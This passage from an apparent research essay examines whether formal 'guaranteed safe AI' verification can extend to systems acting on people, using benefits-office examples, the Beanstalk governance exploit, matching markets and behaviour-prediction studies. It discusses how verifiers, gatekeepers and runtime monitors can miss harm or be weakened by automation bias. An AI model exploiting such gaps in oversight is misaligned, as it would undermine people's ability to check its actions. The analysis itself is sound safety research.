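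Two further objections concern the verifier. Hatfield-Dodds says that large neural networks are far too big for existing verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but the programme would check the network's proposed actions against a world model and leave the network itself unverified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex safe cases, however much computing power it has. Engineers can often avoid such cases by designing simpler systems, and the theorem applies equally to medical software.

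In a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post defending a narrow kind of safety proof, Oregon State University computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible. He regards uncertainty about how a known situation will turn out as a solved problem, but a controller may also face situations that its designers never imagined. To act cautiously in one of these, it must first detect that the situation is new.

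Dietterich's lecture slides, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), show how a system can fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. A neural network learned to classify six kinds of image and then received images of four new kinds. It represented many of the new images much like the familiar ones, so a detector relying on those internal representations could not tell them apart. Training on much more varied data helps, but Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

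A guarantee best withstands this objection when new causes act through channels already in the model. A patient may catch an illness that no doctor has seen, but in the model it can only change how fast glucose enters the blood, how fast it leaves and how insulin acts. If those rates stay within their bounds, the proof holds even if nobody recognises the illness. If a new drug pushes one of them out of bounds, the guarantee no longer applies. So the objection applies to bodies too, but a surprise has fewer ways to invalidate the guarantee there than in a benefits office. A new kind of landlord scheme or a new app for filling in claims may affect the office through a channel that the model doesn't contain.

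The post's author accepted that no general proof of safety is possible in an open world. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions, and the author renamed the post accordingly.

### Whose mind to model

Dickson's best example is a chatbot that must never produce misinformation. The modeller cannot know whose minds the model has to cover, because the recipient of an answer might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger anywhere in the world. It is also unclear what would count as a violation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. An artificial pancreas, by contrast, has one known patient and a glucose range that doctors broadly agree on.

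The modeller could include the mind of everyone an answer might reach, but then, as with the rumour about benefit renewals, giving no answer may be the only option that passes.

Ammann concedes much of this. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers it less suitable when the result depends on individual people's actions in a way that the law of large numbers cannot smooth out. Because of that law, a crowd can be easier to predict than a person, provided its members decide more or less independently.

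For example, suppose the benefits office invites 800 households and each independently has a 40% chance of coming. On average 320 will come, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the office has room for 600 people and expects 200 other visitors, it is overwhelmed only if more than 400 invited households come. The probability of that is below one in a hundred million. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a rumour that raises every household's probability of coming to 90%. On a day with the rumour, an average of 720 will come, and the office will almost certainly be overwhelmed. Adding more households doesn't reduce the 2% chance, because the rumour affects all of them together.

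Ammann sees better prospects for the method in electrical grids, supply chains and verified software, and she argues that protecting such infrastructure would be valuable even if the method were used nowhere else. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the programme's advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but an urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He admitted that different people often make the two claims. Still, evidence that the method works for a power grid is not evidence that it works for advice to the public.

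Proofs about social software have a similar limit. A contribution to the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* proposes formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, a system in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. Formalising them would give people confidence that the software follows the agreed rules, but it wouldn't establish how people will vote or whether they will sell their votes. Hatfield-Dodds makes a related point about proposals to build only passive AI tools. A user can repeatedly ask such a tool for the best next action and send each answer to a robot. The tool then works as an agent, although its code hasn't changed.

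Dickson's argument about timing also looks stronger for AI that acts on people than for AI that acts on machines. He accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, and Ammann reports that success on one benchmark of formal mathematics rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. But Dickson thinks the main obstacles are modelling and specification. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant science, so he doubts that AI at the level of human experts would transform it, and he thinks superintelligence would come too late. He underestimates what a very large number of tireless experts could do. But a benefits office often lacks observations, and extra experts cannot observe how claimants respond to a rule that no office has tried.

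### When the disturbances depend on the controller

In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the virtual patient ate the same meals whichever of five controllers was running.

A medical proof likewise fixes a disturbance set 𝒟 and checks a controller π against it:

for every D in 𝒟: the plant stays safe under π and D

With people, the set may depend on the controller:

for every D in 𝒟(π): the plant stays safe under π and D

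The controller can affect the behaviour it is checked against. If it fails the check, the designer changes it, which can also change what people do. A proof that the new controller withstands people's old behaviour doesn't establish that it withstands their new behaviour.

Suppose 1,000 claimants visit an office over two days, and its staff can see 1,200 people in total. The controller divides the 1,200 places between Monday and Tuesday and publishes the plan. Claimants consider the expected queues when they choose a day. To keep the example simple, claimants can respond to each plan in only one way.

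| Places on Monday / Tuesday | Visitors once they know the plan | Enough places? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 / 600 | 700 / 300 | No |
| 750 / 450 | 800 / 200 | No |
| 900 / 300 | 850 / 150 | Yes |
| 300 / 900 | 400 / 600 | No |

The office starts with 600 places each day, but 700 people come on Monday. It moves 150 places to Monday. The revised plan would meet the recorded demand of 700 and 300, but it fails in use because the shorter queue attracts another 100 people.

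A defender of guarantees can repair this by pooling the responses to every controller in the class Π that the designer might use:

𝒟* = the union of 𝒟(π) over every π in Π

This is again a fixed set. A controller that withstands everything in 𝒟* also withstands its own 𝒟(π), so the proof is valid. But every controller must now also withstand reactions that only other controllers would provoke. In the example, the office would need 850 places on Monday and 600 on Tuesday, 250 more in total than it has. No plan passes, although the third one works. If the office rules out the fourth plan in advance, it needs only 850 and 300 places, and the third plan passes.

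A guarantee is still possible when behaviour depends on the controller, but it requires a bound on behaviour that holds for every controller under consideration and is narrow enough for at least one of them to be shown safe. The artificial pancreas plausibly has such a bound. A patient who trusts the pump may well eat more, but the physical limit on eating is the same for every dosing algorithm. The benefits office has no comparable limit that holds for every set of rules.

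Engineers have only recently begun to study this problem in control theory. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that earlier work on changing systems treats the changes as unrelated to the controller. They give the examples of a self-driving car that alters how pedestrians behave and a famous investor whose strategy influences other investors. In their model, the matrix that carries the system from one state to the next is

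Aₜ = A + Δₜ, where the distribution of Δₜ depends on the controller

They find conditions under which a controller can be optimal for the system that its own use produces. But they assume that Δₜ never exceeds a fixed size, and a benefits office has no bound of that kind. Their results also concern expected cost, not safety in every case.

A related field, robust optimisation, looks for the decision with the best worst case over a set of possible conditions. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, prove that letting the decision alter the set can turn a tractable linear problem into an NP-complete one, for which no known method is fast on all large cases. This makes a good decision harder to find. Once someone proposes a decision, however, its set is fixed, and a modeller who knows that set can check the decision in the ordinary way.

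The dependence can also help. In one of their examples, a traveller chooses a route when roads may be up to 50% longer than expected. The best route has a worst-case length of about 110. If the traveller can also reduce the possible excess on one road of their choice to 10%, a different route becomes best, with a worst case of about 108. A benefits office might similarly narrow the range of arrivals by giving people appointments.

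Dalrymple and colleagues could fit all of this into their framework by including claimants' beliefs about the rules in the state of the world model. The model would then cover reactions to the controller as well as to a single letter. But the office cannot observe those beliefs directly, and it has no records of 𝒟(π) for a controller that nobody has used. Every safety method rests on assumptions, but pointing this out doesn't supply the missing set. This is the sceptics' best argument, and it holds against outcome guarantees wherever nobody can defend a narrow bound on how people will respond.

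### Harm that the monitor misses

People's reactions can hide the evidence a runtime monitor would need to show that the set was wrong. Dietterich describes a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car measures more than two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stayed put. Finding such a near miss requires a causal model of what the person would otherwise have done. A benefits office could similarly miss a decline in its service if claimants gave up on its website and borrowed money from relatives, because its queue would get shorter.

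Human supervisors may not solve this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns of automation bias, operators' tendency to rely too much on predictions that look authoritative. It argues that making the model easier to interpret cannot remove this bias, because the bias comes from how people use explanations. If case officers check fewer decisions once the controller seems reliable, the strength of the safeguard depends on the controller's behaviour.

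The organisation around the system can also change. Dietterich follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating budget cuts and staff turnover as disturbances that a safe system must withstand. These disturbances threaten pumps too, because a manufacturer can cut the team that maintains the pump's software. In a benefits office, however, a single budget cut could remove both the people who update the model and the case officers whose work the model describes.

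The argument over *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how a guarantee can depend on leaving out behaviour that would break it. The post relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules, and originally claimed that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that the proof assumes pedestrians will follow rules too. The author replied that the rules require cars to be cautious around pedestrians, but accepted that a car could still hit someone who jumped out from behind an obstacle. He changed the claim to cover the accidents such cars will "cause" rather than those they will "have".

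## The case for guaranteeing rules and actions instead of outcomes

The revised claim about self-driving cars still makes a promise about the cars but no longer makes one about pedestrians. Designers of an AI system that deals with people could likewise prove what the system may do, or what a procedure permits, without promising anything about what people then do. A benefits office can't realistically prove that no claimant will become destitute, but it could well prove that it never stops a payment without notice and a chance to appeal.

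### Rules that hold whatever people do

Suppose the office must send a notice at least 28 days before it stops a payment, and may not stop the payment while an appeal is open. For every household h and every day t:

if the office stops h's payment on day t, then it sent h a notice on or before day t − 28, and no appeal from h is open on day t

The office's records contain everything needed to check this rule. A short program between the AI system and the payment software can look up the notice and any appeal, and block a stop that breaks the rule. Engineers can prove such a program correct with existing methods, without having to understand the AI system that proposes the stops.

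In the earlier notation, the rule holds for every D, so nobody has to define a disturbance set. The rule holds even if claimants' behaviour depends on the controller, because it covers any behaviour a controller could provoke. The sceptics' best argument was that nobody can supply the set 𝒟(π), but this kind of guarantee doesn't need that set.

But people can be harmed even when the office follows the rule every time. Suppose the office sends 10,000 notices and 15% of households don't read theirs in time. If a fifth of those unread notices were mistaken, 300 eligible households lose their rent money.

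An office can also satisfy the rule by never stopping any payments. If 4,000 households appeal and the tribunal decides 500 cases a week, the last household waits eight weeks, and the office may keep paying many people who no longer qualify. It could add a rule that the tribunal must decide every appeal within 30 days. Meeting that deadline depends on how many people appeal and how many judges are available, so proving that the tribunal will meet it again requires a model of people. A system can obey a ban on one of its own actions whatever the circumstances, but it can't always deliver a result by a deadline.

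The wording of the guarantee also matters, because the office can check whether it sent a notice, but whether the household received it depends on the post and on whether the family has moved. If a claimant appeals by telephone and the clerk forgets to record it, the program will find no open appeal. So even this guarantee depends on some assumptions about people, but they are narrow enough for an auditor to test with a sample of cases.

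### How far the proponents go

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build much of society's infrastructure this way. They define a "provably compliant system" as one that provably meets a formal specification, whether it consists of hardware, software, social arrangements or any mixture. Its main component is the provable contract, secure hardware that permits an action, such as a drone taking off or a machine synthesising DNA, only after checking that a specification is met. The hardware would enforce compliance by blocking violations, instead of relying on people's fear of legal punishment. "Meta-contracts" would control how people create and amend these contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

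The guarantees so far concern actions, but Tegmark and Omohundro also hope to secure good outcomes. They suggest that a top-level meta-contract might encode basic human values, and that networks of contracts could make people bear the costs they impose on others and so might "completely eliminate social dilemmas". A contract can charge a fishing boat for every tonne it lands, but whether the fish survive depends on how the crews respond to the charge. The paper lists provably compliant governance as an unsolved challenge and describes it as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce good results. It also warns that companies have become better at influencing their regulators. If a company can influence the people who write a specification, it can get rules that favour it without breaking the proof.

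Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the scope of guarantees mainly by domain. A suitable domain has a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic dynamics, and her examples of good uses include power grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. She would specify safety as a list of states that the system must not enter, without trying to describe everything people want. For a power grid, such a state might be a frequency outside its limits, which is an outcome that engineers know how to model.

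She also gives examples that concern only actions, such as proving that a developer used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model. Rival companies or governments could check the proof without trusting each other. This use is valuable in its own right, not just as a fallback, because a treaty usually has to specify what its parties do rather than what outcomes follow.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

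The largest practical attempt to develop these methods is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed-safe AI proposal. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

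In November 2025 the programme changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without the programme's funding and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The programme would instead extend its mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of interacting AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

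Ammann, now the programme's director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient and moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools.

Neither reason concerns the difficulty of modelling people, so the change is not evidence that anyone tried to model society and failed. The thesis still lists healthcare triage and epidemiology among possible applications, and its goals still include expressing specifications about outcomes, such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

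But the programme will start with cybersecurity, where guarantees about actions work best. The thesis cites an American military research programme that tested formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. A proof that a program never gives an attacker access to memory can hold whatever the attacker tries, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

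For epidemiological and macroeconomic models, Ammann has the more modest aim of making them easier to audit and combine, without certifying an AI system to act on its own. These fields combine many kinds of evidence, and the causes they study are uncertain. She writes that they may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Suppose one part of an epidemic model assumes that people halve their contacts during a lockdown, while another assumes that they visit shops as usual. A consistency check could find the contradiction, but it couldn't determine how many people will stay at home. An official could reasonably prefer the consistent model, but it wouldn't provide a bound on the number of deaths.

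The thesis also raises the questions of who should choose the specifications and how the people affected can contest them. These questions matter more when the guarantee covers only rules, because the proof then doesn't protect against a bad rule.

### Procedures that reward honesty

Mechanism design offers a way to say something about people without predicting them. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever everyone else does. If person i truly has preferences p, then for any false report q and any reports R from everybody else:

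i likes the result of (p, R) at least as much as the result of (q, R)

This has the form of a worst-case guarantee in which the disturbance set contains everything other people could report. Even with a set this wide, some useful procedures satisfy the condition.

One of them is deferred acceptance, which matches applicants with programmes. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and a computer applies to their first choice for them. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next programme on their lists. The places become final only when no rejected applicant has a programme left to try.

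Suppose Dana and Eli are applying to a master's programme that has one place with a scholarship and one without. Dana wants the scholarship place, but the programme prefers Eli. Eli might want that place too, or he might prefer another university that would take him.

| Dana's list | If Eli wants the scholarship place | If Eli prefers the other university |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship place first | Dana gets the unfunded place | Dana gets the scholarship |
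| Unfunded place first | Dana gets the unfunded place | Dana gets the unfunded place |

Dana loses nothing by listing the scholarship first. If the programme rejects her for it, she applies for the unfunded place and is just as sure to get it as if she had listed that place first. If she decides she has no chance at the scholarship and lists the unfunded place first, she misses out on the scholarship whenever Eli goes elsewhere.

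### Why people misreport anyway

In 2014, Israel adopted a version of deferred acceptance for graduate programmes in psychology. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, used it to test whether applicants rank programmes truthfully. Researchers usually can't see what applicants want, but some of these programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship. The scholarships carried prestige and no obligations, and the larger ones were worth over $23,000 a year. Almost anyone willing to take the unfunded place should therefore have ranked the funded one above it.

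Across two years, 704 lists included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered a funded one. In 137 of them, or 19.5%, the applicant ranked the funded place lower or left it out. These were psychology graduates making an important decision, and every email and letter from the matching system advised them to rank honestly. The online form also showed a warning if they had ranked only some of a programme's places.

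Of the 289 lists that included several such programmes, 24 ranked the funded place higher for one programme but not for another. A general dislike of scholarships can't explain that, although a few applicants may have had private reasons to avoid them. Another 73 lists included both places but in the wrong order, so the effort of making a long list can't explain those, though it may have deterred some applicants. When the researchers telephoned applicants after the 2015 match, they most often said that their chances were slim or that they hoped to improve their chances of admission.

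Hassidim and colleagues estimate that only three to ten applicants lost a scholarship because of these errors, but they could not detect other misreporting, such as leaving out a favourite programme. Applicants whom no programme found acceptable were about twice as likely to make the detectable error. A later version of the paper came out in 2020 as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*. The market design blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020) notes that researchers have since observed similar behaviour in other markets.

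The theorem about deferred acceptance proves that honesty is the best strategy, but whether people follow that strategy is an empirical question. This matters because the algorithm works from the lists people submit. It guarantees that no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to their assigned matches according to those lists, but the guarantee may not hold for their real preferences if the lists don't reflect them.

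Better explanations may help. *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) found in a laboratory experiment that telling participants their best strategy made them more truthful under deferred acceptance. But the Israeli applicants had received that advice repeatedly, so explanation alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, *obvious strategy-proofness*. A procedure meets it if, at any point where a person could first act dishonestly, the best result they could get by doing so is no better than the worst they could get by staying honest. People can then see that honesty is their best choice without working out what others might do.

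Li's experiment included a procedure that is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Eighteen groups of four people played ten rounds each. In each round, the players saw four cash prizes worth up to $1.25, learned their own priority score from 1 to 10, and ranked the prizes. A computer then gave each player, from the highest score to the lowest, the remaining prize they had ranked highest. Everyone's best strategy was to rank the prizes by value, but 29.0% of the lists were not in that order. In 36.1% of rounds, the prizes went to different people than they would have if everyone had ranked them by value. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a player with the lowest score was about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than one with the highest. The scores were random, so low expectations seem to cause some of the errors.

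The same game becomes obviously strategy-proof if the players take turns picking from the remaining prizes, because taking the largest is then plainly best. When players must submit a list in advance, an honest list wins the smallest prize at worst, and a dishonest list could, with luck, win a larger one.

Hassidim and colleagues cite a proof by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can reproduce the results of deferred acceptance in general. A designer may therefore have to accept a worse allocation to get rules that people will follow correctly.

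### A vote that followed the rules

Honest mistakes by applicants did limited damage in Israel, but a cryptocurrency project called Beanstalk lost far more when someone used its voting rules exactly as written. Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to keep a steady price, and software on the Ethereum network carried out its users' decisions. Users received votes in proportion to the assets they deposited. An emergency procedure let anyone carry out a proposal that was at least 24 hours old and was backed by two-thirds of the voting weight.

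Stephens describes the attack on Beanstalk in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. On 16 April 2022, the attacker deposited enough to submit two proposals. One offered $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund and drew most of the attention. The other delegated its actions to an address that did not yet contain any code, so voters could not see what it would do. A day later, the attacker borrowed over a billion dollars through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower takes and repays them within a single transaction. Depositing the money gave the attacker about 79% of the votes. Within the same transaction, the attacker used the emergency procedure to carry out the hidden proposal, took Beanstalk's assets, and repaid the loans.

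Most accounts put the loss at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement, counts about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. The software correctly checked the proposal's age and its share of the votes.

The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk, but Beanstalk had no formal proof. Beanstalk Farms' *Omniscia Audit of Beanstalk Completed* (2022) announced the audit two weeks before the attack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the exploited code differed from the code it had audited, and that the developers disputed this. Either way, a proof that the emergency procedure required 24 hours and two-thirds of the votes would have been correct, but it would not have protected anyone's money.

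### Whether a better specification would have helped

A defender of provable rules would reply that Beanstalk had the wrong specification. Its own leaders, in a statement quoted by CoinDesk (2022), blamed the lack of a "flash loan resistant measure" of the vote. The usual remedy is to count voting power as it stood at a fixed moment before voting began, so that money borrowed later adds no votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes a time-weighted version.

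The Verge's *Beanstalk dismissed governance attacks lost 182 million* reports that users had asked about flash loans in the project's chat and that the founders dismissed their concerns. Critics therefore can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, although the development team called the flaw "previously-unknown". The case for guaranteeing rules holds for this attack, because a modest rule change would have stopped it and checking that change would not have required a model of the voters.

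It would not have stopped someone with enough money of their own. Stephens, whose company sells security audits, points out that the loan only made the attack cheap, since any holder with enough tokens could have passed the same proposal. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations governed by such votes, notes that a majority of tokens can usually approve anything. Many of these organisations have holders large enough to take control, and the temptation is greatest when the treasury is worth more than the tokens that control it.

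The survey also describes a legitimate case of a majority emptying a treasury, in which DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and share its money among all of them in proportion to their holdings. A specification can distinguish that payout from theft by requiring every payout to be proportional, or by preventing any vote from moving a user's deposit to someone else. Both are rules about actions, and a verifier could check them without predicting how anyone will vote.

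Further rules would have to cover less direct methods. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes a large holder known as Humpy, who accumulated votes in a different protocol and opposed a proposal to stop a pool Humpy profited from. Each new rule can block a method that someone has thought of. To show that the rules block every way a majority could enrich itself at others' expense, the designers would have to define that harm and model what voters could do with their remaining powers.

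They could instead reduce those powers until little harm is possible, but Beanstalk had its emergency procedure to repair faults and adjust to volatile markets quickly. A rule that stops any vote from affecting deposits may also stop an urgent repair to the code that holds them. A benefits office would face a similar choice if it wanted the power to suspend its 28-day notice rule during a wave of fraud.

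## Whether human behaviour can be predicted well enough, and for how long

A guarantee about outcomes, such as how quickly appeals finish or whether visitors overwhelm the benefits office, requires some knowledge of how people behave. Nobody has equations for tenants' behaviour like those for glucose and insulin, and this is a large part of Dickson's case against the programme. One possible substitute is a model that is fitted to records of what people have done and doesn't explain why they did it.

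Whether such a model is good enough depends on what the office needs from it. If the office is considering texting a reminder to every household whose claim is about to expire, it might want to know how much the text raises the share of forms returned on time, whether a particular household will return its form, or how many households could fail to return theirs in the worst case. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If a trial finds that the text raises on-time returns from 80% to 82%, the text may have persuaded 2% of households and put off nobody, or it may have persuaded 5% and led another 3% to throw the form away because they took the text for a scam. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without the text. A specification that covers every eligible household has to cover any that the text puts off.

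### Predicting what happens to one family

The largest public test of individual prediction is probably the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. Researchers had repeatedly interviewed the parents, teachers and children, and had visited the families' homes. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, along with the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The contestants had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

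There were six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main carer was laid off, and whether the carer took part in job training. Salganik and colleagues scored each set of predictions as follows:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the training average for everyone)

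A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, which means that the typical error was about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were about 0.05, and the typical error was less than 3% smaller.

Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The contest was easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from the age-15 results of similar families.

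The teams competed in 2017, and newer methods might do better. But the entries used very different techniques, and their predictions were still closer to one another than to the true outcomes. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, which suggests that the data lacked important information and that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Salganik and Edin describe three of the children in a talk about this work, *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (2024). One girl, whom they call Bella, had a predicted grade average of 3.06 and a real one of 1.50. Her father had died, and her mother had become depressed and withdrawn. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the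 predicted 3.04. A neighbour had got her ready for school on many mornings, her grandparents had housed her and her mother, and an aunt had given her mother a job. Hennessy's predicted average was 2.71, but her real one was 1.25. She fought constantly with her mother and was so worried about her that she couldn't concentrate in class.

Salganik and Edin class what happened to Bella as unmeasurable, Lola's helpers as unmeasured, and Hennessy's relationship with her mother as imperfectly measured. Collecting the same variables from more families would not reduce these kinds of error. The office could ask about some of the missing factors, such as helpful neighbours, but it cannot record a death that has not happened yet.

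For eviction, layoff and job training, the contestants' predictions also had large errors for families who experienced the event and small errors for everyone else. The families with large errors are the ones a benefits office would most want to predict correctly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, 21% had experienced a layoff and 23% had received job training, and that these differences make the R² scores hard to compare. A model that predicts "no eviction" for everyone would be right 94% of the time but would miss every family that was evicted.

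A guarantee doesn't need exact predictions, but good predictions would have let the office narrow the range of behaviour the guarantee must cover for each household. With scores this low, the office has to keep each household's range almost as wide as the whole population's.

### Predicting an average effect

Averages are much easier to measure. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), tested 54 ways of encouraging 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists in small teams designed the four-week programmes, which mixed messages with small rewards. Of the programmes, 45% produced a statistically significant rise in weekly visits, of between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered tiny payments for coming back after a missed workout.

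Experts were much worse at forecasting these effects than the experiment was at measuring them. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed the gym study and four others in which researchers had asked behavioural scientists to forecast the results. Four of the five allow a simple comparison:

| What the experts forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Measured result |
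|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people after text messages | 24 academics | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect of trials run by two US government "nudge units", in percentage points | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding replicates | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

In the gym, vaccination and nudge-unit studies, Bowen found that the experts would have made smaller errors by assuming that no intervention had any effect. In the fifth study, 213 economists forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under various incentives. Their forecasts were no more accurate than a straight line drawn between three results they had already seen.

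Forecasters don't always revise their forecasts when they get relevant evidence. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* found that academics and policy practitioners remained about as optimistic after learning that a pilot of the same intervention had found no effect. Self-described experts in the subject were especially slow to adjust.

Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, thinks the gym study is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks. Each judge saw only three of the programmes, and each programme received just 17 forecasts from lay people, nine from public health academics and five from practitioners, which is too few to show that nobody can rank the programmes. In the later vaccination trial, lay people's forecasts correlated at 0.6 with the results, while forecasts from the scientists who had designed the messages showed no correlation. Collins also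 reports that these scientists underestimated the effect, whereas the academics in Bowen's analysis overestimated it. A few very high guesses may have pulled up Bowen's average, since his confidence interval for that study is very wide.

Even so, the office shouldn't rely on a panel of experts to predict how strongly claimants will respond to a reminder text. Suppose 100,000 claims come up for renewal each month and the experts expect the text to bring in another five forms per hundred. If the true figure is one and a half, the office will have planned for 3,500 forms a month that never arrive. Assuming that the text has no effect would be safer, and Bowen's results suggest that it would often be more accurate too. But zero isn't the worst case, because a text might discourage people from responding. One gym message, which told members that many Americans exercise, had a slightly negative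 estimated effect, though the difference was well within chance.

The office could run its own experiment, as Collins recommends, and get a good estimate for its own claimants in the months of the trial. Collins would not apply the gym results much beyond similar gyms, because everyone in the study was already a member and had signed up for a programme to build better habits. A controller that keeps proposing new policies would need a new trial for each, and the people in each trial would have no guarantee while it ran.

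### Models trained on human choices

A general model of human behaviour could let the office try out policies on simulated claimants first. The best-known attempt is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, covering more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. They used this text to train additional parameters, 0.15% of the total, in Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions around them.

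The usual measure of such a model is its negative log-likelihood, which for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better. On participants whose data Binz and colleagues had held back, Centaur averaged 0.44 and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a specialised model.

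Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data. When a familiar gambling task gained a third option, it assigned a probability of about 66% to the choices people made, against 38% for a specialised model. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, the figure was only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama without the extra training. This is impressive for a single model and shows that useful predictions don't always need a separate theory for each task.

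However, Centaur makes these predictions from the person's real earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) points out that predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices. Its example is a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice after several turns and switch. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most turns, because people mostly repeat themselves, but it may never switch if it has to play the game alone.

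When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. The untrained Llama switched more convincingly, although it had been worse at predicting individual choices. The benchmark was a standard mathematical model of learning, not new human data. In a card-sorting test that requires players to notice a hidden change of rule, Centaur made far more errors than people do. The two papers disagree about a third task, which measures how much people explore when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people did, while Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do.

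A verifier that checks a new benefits policy would face the harder version of the prediction problem. Nobody has made real choices under an untried policy, so the verifier would have to simulate months of claimants' decisions, with each decision depending on the simulated results of earlier ones. Most claimants who renewed on paper last year will do so again this year, and a model could score very well just by predicting that. Its score would not show how well it predicts what claimants will do when the office stops accepting paper.

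Some critics dispute what Binz and colleagues inferred about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and adds that its developers toned down their claim that it is a unified model of cognition when they published the work in a journal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar theoretical doubts. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator needn't explain anything if its output is realistic, just as the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

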